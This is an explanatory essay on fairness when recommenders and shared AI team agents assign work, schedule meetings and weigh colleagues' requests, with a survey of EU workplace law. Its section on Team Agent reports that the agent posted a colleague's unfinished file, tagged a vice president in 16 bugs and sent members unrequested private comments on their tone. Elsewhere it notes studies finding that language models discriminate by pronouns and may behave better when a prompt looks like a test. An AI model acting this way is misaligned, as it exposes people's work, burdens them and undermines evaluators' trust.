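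An assistant that recommends reviewers based on past reviews creates a feedback loop. Suppose Ana and Eli are equally good at reviewing changes to a program, but by chance Ana has reviewed six and Eli four. If the assistant always picks whoever has done more, Ana gets all of the next 100 reviews, and the totals become 106 and 4. If it picks each of them with a probability equal to their share of past reviews, Ana gets an average of 60 of the next 100 and Eli gets 40, so the gap grows from 2 reviews to an average of 22.

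The loop can continue after its original cause is gone. Murphy-Hill and colleagues describe a woman who gains formal responsibility for some code in 2022, but the software is still less likely to recommend her because of her low number of reviews in 2021.

A simulation replayed the history of five parts of Google's codebase to estimate the size of the effect. Code authors chose the reviewer 80% of the time, and the recommender chose the rest of the time. The authors were 25% more likely to pick a man than a woman. When the recommender took past reviews into account, men averaged 106 reviews and women 90. When it ignored them, the averages were 104 and 93. Most of the gap came from the authors' choices, but the recommender's use of past reviews widened it by almost half.

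Google then reduced the weight of familiarity in the real recommender. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared April to September 2021 with the same months of 2020. The share of women who received at least one of the routine changes to review rose from 35% to 43%, and the share of men rose from 48% to 53%. For a typical small change, the chance that the first reviewer approved it went from 85.1% to 84.8%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The work was therefore spread a little more evenly, with no clear loss of quality on this measure, but there was no comparison group, so other changes at Google may have contributed.

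Some other recommenders are designed to spread reviews directly. Several use the length of each person's queue, which protects people from overload but does less for those who get too few reviews. If Ana clears her queue every day, it is as short as Eli's, and she still ranks first because she has more experience. Counting completed reviews avoids this problem. Murphy-Hill and colleagues describe a tool at the telecommunications company Ericsson that compares each engineer's reviews over the past 30 days with the average. Engineers surveyed by the tool's developers were evenly split on whether it had spread the work. Another recommender, by Mirsaeedi and Rigby, counts reviews over three months to limit how much knowledge a team loses when someone leaves.

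### Language models that assign tasks

Google's recommender used a fixed set of signals, but a language model that assigns tasks can be influenced by anything in a person's profile, including details irrelevant to the work. *Once Upon a Team* (2026) tested three models that chose members for simulated software teams and assigned them tasks. All three were less likely to select candidates who used they/them pronouns, particularly for organizational and intellectual tasks. Pronouns and country also influenced who got which task, even after adjustment for other differences between the profiles, though the details varied by model.

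A member's country is an especially awkward signal for a team like Eli's. To schedule meetings, an assistant may need to know that a member lives far away, and that could then affect which bugs it gives them.

Such results don't justify a general claim about which groups language models favor. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) reviews earlier audits of how models allocate resources and opportunities, and finds that they conflict, sometimes about the same model. The results may depend on the task, or on whether the model rates people one at a time or compares several. Models may also behave better when a prompt looks like a test.

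The wording of a task can reverse the bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a study of recruitment, found that some models favored non-White candidates over White ones when a job advertisement used inclusive language. When the advertisement used coded phrases about cultural fit, some models put non-White candidates at a disadvantage. A manager who asks an assistant to find "someone who'll fit in" for a project could therefore get a different name than a manager who lists the required skills.

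These biases depended on the model seeing an explicit demographic label, so a simple precaution may be to remove names, pronouns and locations from profiles before the model assigns tasks, and keep locations only for scheduling. This would not stop the feedback loop, because a list of past assignments still reflects whatever bias produced them. A firm can also test its own assistant by submitting the same real task many times with two members' personal details swapped. That would be more informative than a published audit of a different task.

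### Introducing newcomers to senior managers

A newcomer has no past assignments and often no contacts, but an assistant can arrange introductions. *Virtual water coolers* (Choudhury, Lane and Bojinov, 2023) reports a randomized field experiment on such introductions at a large global firm whose summer interns worked remotely. Some interns joined informal video meetings between a small group and a senior manager. The results indicate that such meetings may improve interns' performance.

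Business Insider reports that the study covered 1,370 interns, and that those who had such conversations with managers were significantly more likely to get a permanent job. If the firm had a fixed number of jobs to offer, some of those jobs may otherwise have gone to other interns. In that case, an assistant that arranged meetings only for interns who asked would widen the gap between confident interns and shy ones. Drawing names at random or inviting everyone in turn would avoid this.

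The experiment took place in the summer of 2020, when everyone at the firm was working remotely, according to a World Bank blog post, so the interns were no more distant than anyone else. A remote employee whose colleagues share an office might benefit more from such a meeting, because they have fewer other chances to meet a manager, or less, if the manager soon forgets them among the people they see every day.

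### What it costs to spread the work

An assistant can break the feedback loop in several ways. Suppose Ana now catches 90% of the faults in a change because of her experience, while Eli catches 80%. The table shows what happens to the next 100 reviews.

| Rule | Ana's reviews | Eli's reviews | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the more experienced | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Toss a coin for one review in ten, give Ana the rest | 95 | 5 (on average) | 89.5% |
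| Reserve one review in five for Eli | 80 | 20 | 88% |
| Give nobody more than 60 | 60 | 40 | 86% |
| Alternate | 50 | 50 | 85% |

The coin toss is the least burdensome option, but like the lottery version of the Tetris algorithm, it can leave Eli without a turn for long stretches. Guaranteeing Eli at least one review in five prevents this.

These figures assume that Eli never improves. Suppose he matches Ana after 20 reviews. If each change contains one fault, the team misses two extra faults in total while he learns, whichever rule it uses. He reaches 20 reviews after the team has done 100 with the floor, or about 400 with the coin toss. After that, spreading the work causes no extra misses, and the team has a second expert when Ana goes on leave. If the assistant always picks Ana, the team avoids the two extra misses but never finds out that Eli could have learned.

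A limit on how much one person can get works well with two people but may fail in a larger team. If Ana can have no more than 60 reviews, the assistant may give the other 40 to the second most experienced engineer, and Eli still gets none. Limits are better at stopping a few people or teams from taking everything. In an article on the research by Cowgill and colleagues, the American Association for Physician Leadership mentions one such limit, on how many top performers one manager can hire. That could help weaker managers and the people who work for them.

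The loss in quality also depends on how much it matters who does the work. Google's routine changes could go to many different engineers, and sharing them more widely made little difference to quality. At the software company, choosing the right person raised the score by a third over a random choice, so a large floor would lower the score substantially, but a small one might not. If the company filled a fifth of its jobs by deferred acceptance and the rest by its own score, and the two groups didn't compete for the same people, the average score would fall from 0.80 to about 0.77.

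A team can reduce the downside further by choosing which tasks to reserve. An urgent fault in the payment system should go to whoever can fix it fastest, while a routine change can go to someone who needs the practice. Some of the reserved tasks still have to teach a useful skill or get noticed.

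## Reports from workplaces that share software or an AI agent

The recommender at Google only picked code reviewers, while Team Agent, the assistant Qadri and colleagues studied, could book meetings, file bugs, summarize chats and comment on documents for the same people in the same week. A team member could therefore lose out in several ways at once.

### A proactive agent in more than 20 teams

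Over five months, Team Agent posted more than 11,000 responses. Each team had its own copy with its own memory. An administrator chose which shared folders it could read, and every member signed a consent form first. Eleven of the 17 people interviewed were software engineers. Four of the 17 had used the agent for a week and four for five months. The agent's developers are among the paper's authors, but separate researchers ran the interviews, and the developers saw only the researchers' conclusions and anonymized quotes.

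Many of the breakdowns involved rules that nobody had written down. The agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, so it cited old notes as if they were settled policy. It flagged differences between successive drafts as contradictions, and one morning its comments interrupted many developers. It tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. When someone asked a colleague how a poster was coming along, the agent posted a link to the unfinished file, which its maker didn't want anyone to see yet.

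The agent also misread conversations. When two colleagues were happily debating something in the chat, it offered to book a meeting that neither wanted, and they had to decline. One participant described asking for help in a group chat. The agent's reply didn't help, but colleagues assumed that somebody was dealing with the problem, so nobody else answered. This may affect new hires most, because they ask for help more often than most colleagues.

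### Who gained and lost influence

The evidence from Qadri and colleagues is anecdotal because they did not measure influence. One engineer had shared a design document that got lost in the chat. A month later, a technical lead asked the agent about design documents. The agent found that one, and the lead approved it. In a channel with 1,500 members, two people were dominating the conversation, and the agent nudged them to continue in a side thread. Both actions helped people whose messages would otherwise have been overlooked.

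Other effects favored people who already had some control. One participant objected to private messages from the agent and couldn't remember the team agreeing to them. Teams could limit such messages to an approved list of members, so whoever managed the list had a say over them that this participant apparently lacked. Some people moved sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, into private chats without the agent. A colleague left out of such a chat can't read the discussion or find out about it from the agent.

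The agent also sent people private comments about their tone. One participant felt a need to be "super positive all the time", and another suspected that their team was using its chat less. A warning from the software could put more pressure on a new hire with an unpopular objection than on a manager, though the interviews don't compare the two. But one manager liked the idea because the agent might point out a manager's bad behavior when nobody else dared to.

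### Reasons that never reach the agent

*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) describes three more teams that work with AI agents. In one, a small scientific team, the agent asked questions one at a time before it wrote any analysis code, and the members often worked out the answers together. One question drew different answers from three people, which exposed a disagreement they hadn't noticed. But the software was designed for one person typing, and much of the discussion that led to agreement never reached the agent. If a member gave in on condition that the team reconsider in March, the agent might record the decision without the condition.

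The second team, which did machine learning research, rarely recorded the reasons for its decisions. People who missed a meeting had to ask colleagues what had happened, and those conversations left no record for the next person. Members who work part-time or live far away are likely to miss the most meetings.

The third team was the researchers' own. It kept transcripts of all its meetings, 186 by the time of writing, but its agents consulted the written goals and specifications first. The team's thinking often changed without those files being updated. An objection recorded in a transcript could therefore have no effect on what an agent did, even though the agent was able to read it.

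These are small case studies, which Lindley and colleagues present as illustrations. They didn't track whose reasons got lost.

Members may also choose not to contribute. *CHOIR* (2025) reports a month-long trial of a chatbot that used lab documents to answer questions in the Slack workspaces of four university research labs. Members tended to ask questions privately, so the lab directors couldn't see what the documents left unclear. Students often avoided adding to the documents because they found it hard to turn personal experience into general advice.

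### When only written information counts

Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) tells customers that agents learn about a team entirely from text they can search, such as chats, code, documents and meeting notes. For an agent, "if it's not written down and accessible, it doesn't exist." The paper advises companies to make new channels public within the organization by default and to record every decision.

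This could help Eli, who can't join a hallway conversation in an office several time zones away. If his colleagues write down what they decided there, both he and the assistant can read it. The written record could also help a new hire who doesn't yet know whom to ask.

People who can't easily put their reasons in writing where everyone can see them are the most likely to lose out. They include people who write slowly in a third language, settle things by phone or have something they want to keep private from colleagues. Posting that you have chemotherapy on Tuesdays may be much harder than posting that you prefer mornings. This is an inference from how the agents get their information, and none of these studies measured it.

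A constraint that a member tells Claude privately doesn't carry over to the team's channel, because Anthropic keeps Claude's notes from one-to-one messages separate from its notes on the channel. Team Agent's developers kept private conversations separate in much the same way. The member can instead post the constraint in the channel without the reason ("not available on Tuesdays"), if the team has agreed not to ask why.

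### Whom the products heed

By default, Claude Tag takes requests from anyone in a channel where it works, and anyone there can redirect a task that a colleague started. In Anthropic's example, Jordan asks for a status report at 9:02, Sam adds an instruction at 9:06 and Claude posts the result at 9:08. Anthropic's guide doesn't explain what happens if Jordan and Sam want incompatible things. People who are online together have the most opportunity to shape the result. Eli, who is asleep during this exchange, could ask for changes when he wakes up, but by then his colleagues may have acted on the report.

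Claude's notes belong to the channel, not to individuals, and any member can read, correct or delete them. Anthropic advises teams to keep saved instructions short and to remove entries that no longer apply. A colleague who thought Eli's childcare arrangements had changed could therefore delete the note that protects his afternoons. Claude saves some facts on its own, such as decisions made in the channel, but members have to tell it if they want it to behave differently. Anthropic tells users that Claude adapts to instructions but "won't guess that you want it to".

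A team can better protect such a rule by putting it in the channel instructions, which outrank the notes. According to Anthropic, channel members who belong to the company's Claude organization can edit these instructions unless an administrator restricts editing to administrators. This restriction would stop a colleague from quietly removing Eli's protected hours, but Eli would then need an administrator whenever his hours changed.

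Companies can exclude people from using the assistant too. Anthropic says that if an employee's role doesn't include access, Claude can read their replies in a colleague's thread as context but doesn't act on them. By default, Claude is off in any channel that includes a guest (a person with limited access to the workspace, such as a contractor). This gives a team that wants to use Claude a reason to move its discussion to a channel without the contractor. Under a middle setting, guests can make requests but can't stop a task.

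Other vendors have different rules for who controls an agent and who can use it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack* describes a setup process in which whoever configures an agent writes its instructions for the channel and chooses whether it answers all relevant messages or only those that mention it. In Microsoft Teams, channel members without a Copilot license can see the Channel Agent's answers but can't ask it anything, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Channel Agent Brings AI Interactions to Teams Channels* (2026). If a firm bought licenses only for permanent staff, temporary staff couldn't ask the agent their own questions.

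Microsoft's note-taking agent, Facilitator, can disadvantage people who share a meeting room. Microsoft warns that unless voice recognition is on, the notes attribute remarks made in the room to the room itself, not to the person who spoke. An employee who joins from their own computer might therefore get credit for an idea while an intern in the room doesn't.

These settings determine who can address an assistant, but not whose wish prevails when two people with equal access disagree. Using ordinary code instead of the language model to apply fixed rules can make that choice less arbitrary. *Engineering an Agentic Scheduler*, by Sze and Zhang, describes a system that plans martial arts training for several teams. Code checks session lengths, rest days and clashes, while the model interprets looser wishes, such as a light Friday, and a person reviews the schedule. However, the model also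 looks for preferred times in past schedules, so an office version could wrongly infer from Eli's attendance at 3 a.m. that Eli approves of the time.

### What developers' rules leave to the company

The January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, by Askell and Carlsmith, allows for several users with different authority. A business that deploys Claude can tell it how to prioritize them, and one user might be in charge of a project's design while another controls its resources. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend basing authority on responsibility for a task instead of seniority alone. The business still has to decide who is responsible for what and tell Claude.

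OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source in a "chain of command", with OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions and developers' above users'. When two instructions are at the same level, the later one can replace the earlier one. This makes sense when one person changes their mind, but in a group chat where everyone counts as a user, it could let a colleague's message displace Eli's simply because it came later. Tests such as Muses-Bench could show whether models behave this way, but a developer can avoid the risk by specifying who decides what.

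A company that deploys a shared assistant therefore has to decide at least who has authority over which matters, which constraints nobody can override, and how the assistant should choose between people with equal authority. If the company leaves the last decision open, the model will usually make that decision itself, as Du's experiments showed.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

An organization can also specify its rule exactly and still overlook a whole group. In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California ranked employees by score to decide who would get its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, doctors still in training, made the list, though many were treating COVID-19 patients. Some administrators, and some doctors who saw patients remotely, ranked higher.

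The algorithm that hospital leaders blamed and described as complex was a simple scoring formula that added up points, with no machine learning. People had chosen every input and how many points it was worth.

MIT Technology Review published an analysis of the formula that month. Older employees got more points, and those over 65 or under 25 got a bonus. Most residents were too young to score well on age and too old for the under-25 bonus. Employees also got points based on how common COVID-19 had been among staff in their role and department. These figures combined infections caught from patients with those caught elsewhere. They also suited staff with a fixed workplace, while residents rotate between departments. In an email reported by ProPublica, a chief resident told colleagues that residents had no assigned location to enter into the calculation. The third set of inputs came from state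 health guidelines.

This could happen without anyone intending to harm residents, because the formula relied on information that fit permanent staff better. Similarly, an assistant that learns from recorded activity will have the least information about contractors and new hires.

Leaders learned of the problem on a Tuesday, when the list included only five residents. They added two more and kept the formula. On Friday, residents protested at the first vaccination event. The leaders then apologized, accepted responsibility and promised to revise the plan to give residents earlier access.

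A simple count of doses by job had shown the error before anyone was vaccinated, so the failure was in how leaders responded. Residents could correct that because there were more than a thousand of them and the stakes were obvious. A single team member who keeps getting bad meeting times has neither advantage, so someone with the power to change the rule needs to look at the count.

### What EU law covers

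The European Union's AI Act treats some workplace systems as high-risk, including those intended to allocate tasks based on individual behavior or personal traits and those intended to monitor and evaluate workers. An assistant that gives each bug to whoever has fixed similar ones fastest would probably count as high-risk, while one that only looks for a free hour in five calendars probably wouldn't. The Act exempts some systems that do narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people.

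Employers that use a high-risk system must assign a competent person to oversee it and inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it. Workers can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on the purpose for which its developer supplies it, so a general chat assistant isn't high-risk just because someone could use it to assign work. But a company that gives such an assistant a high-risk purpose can also take on the developer's legal duties. A manager might do this without realizing it by telling the assistant to assign tasks based on people's past performance.

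Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these rules apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. An employer should check the Act's current consolidated text before relying on the later date. The Act's ban on inferring emotions at work has applied since February 2025, but it concerns biometric data such as faces and voices, so it would not cover Team Agent's comments on the tone of written messages.

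Older laws cover more of an ordinary team's decisions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, Eli could ask what personal data his employer's assistant holds about him and have errors corrected. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions, but only if they have legal or similarly significant effects, which would include a dismissal but almost certainly not the scheduling of one inconvenient meeting.

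The Working Time Directive may help Eli more, if he works in an EU country. It generally requires 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24. If he finishes work at 6 p.m. and joins a call at 3 a.m., he has had only nine. National laws can exempt some people, such as managers who set their own hours. Equality law also requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers, so an assistant may not be free to treat a medical constraint as just another preference.

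The strongest rules on software that allocates work are in the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026. It requires companies such as delivery and ride-hailing platforms to explain their automated systems, have people oversee them and review contested decisions. It doesn't cover an ordinary office team like Eli's. He has some rights if the assistant judges his performance or cuts into his rest, but none of these laws entitles him to a fair share of the convenient meeting times.
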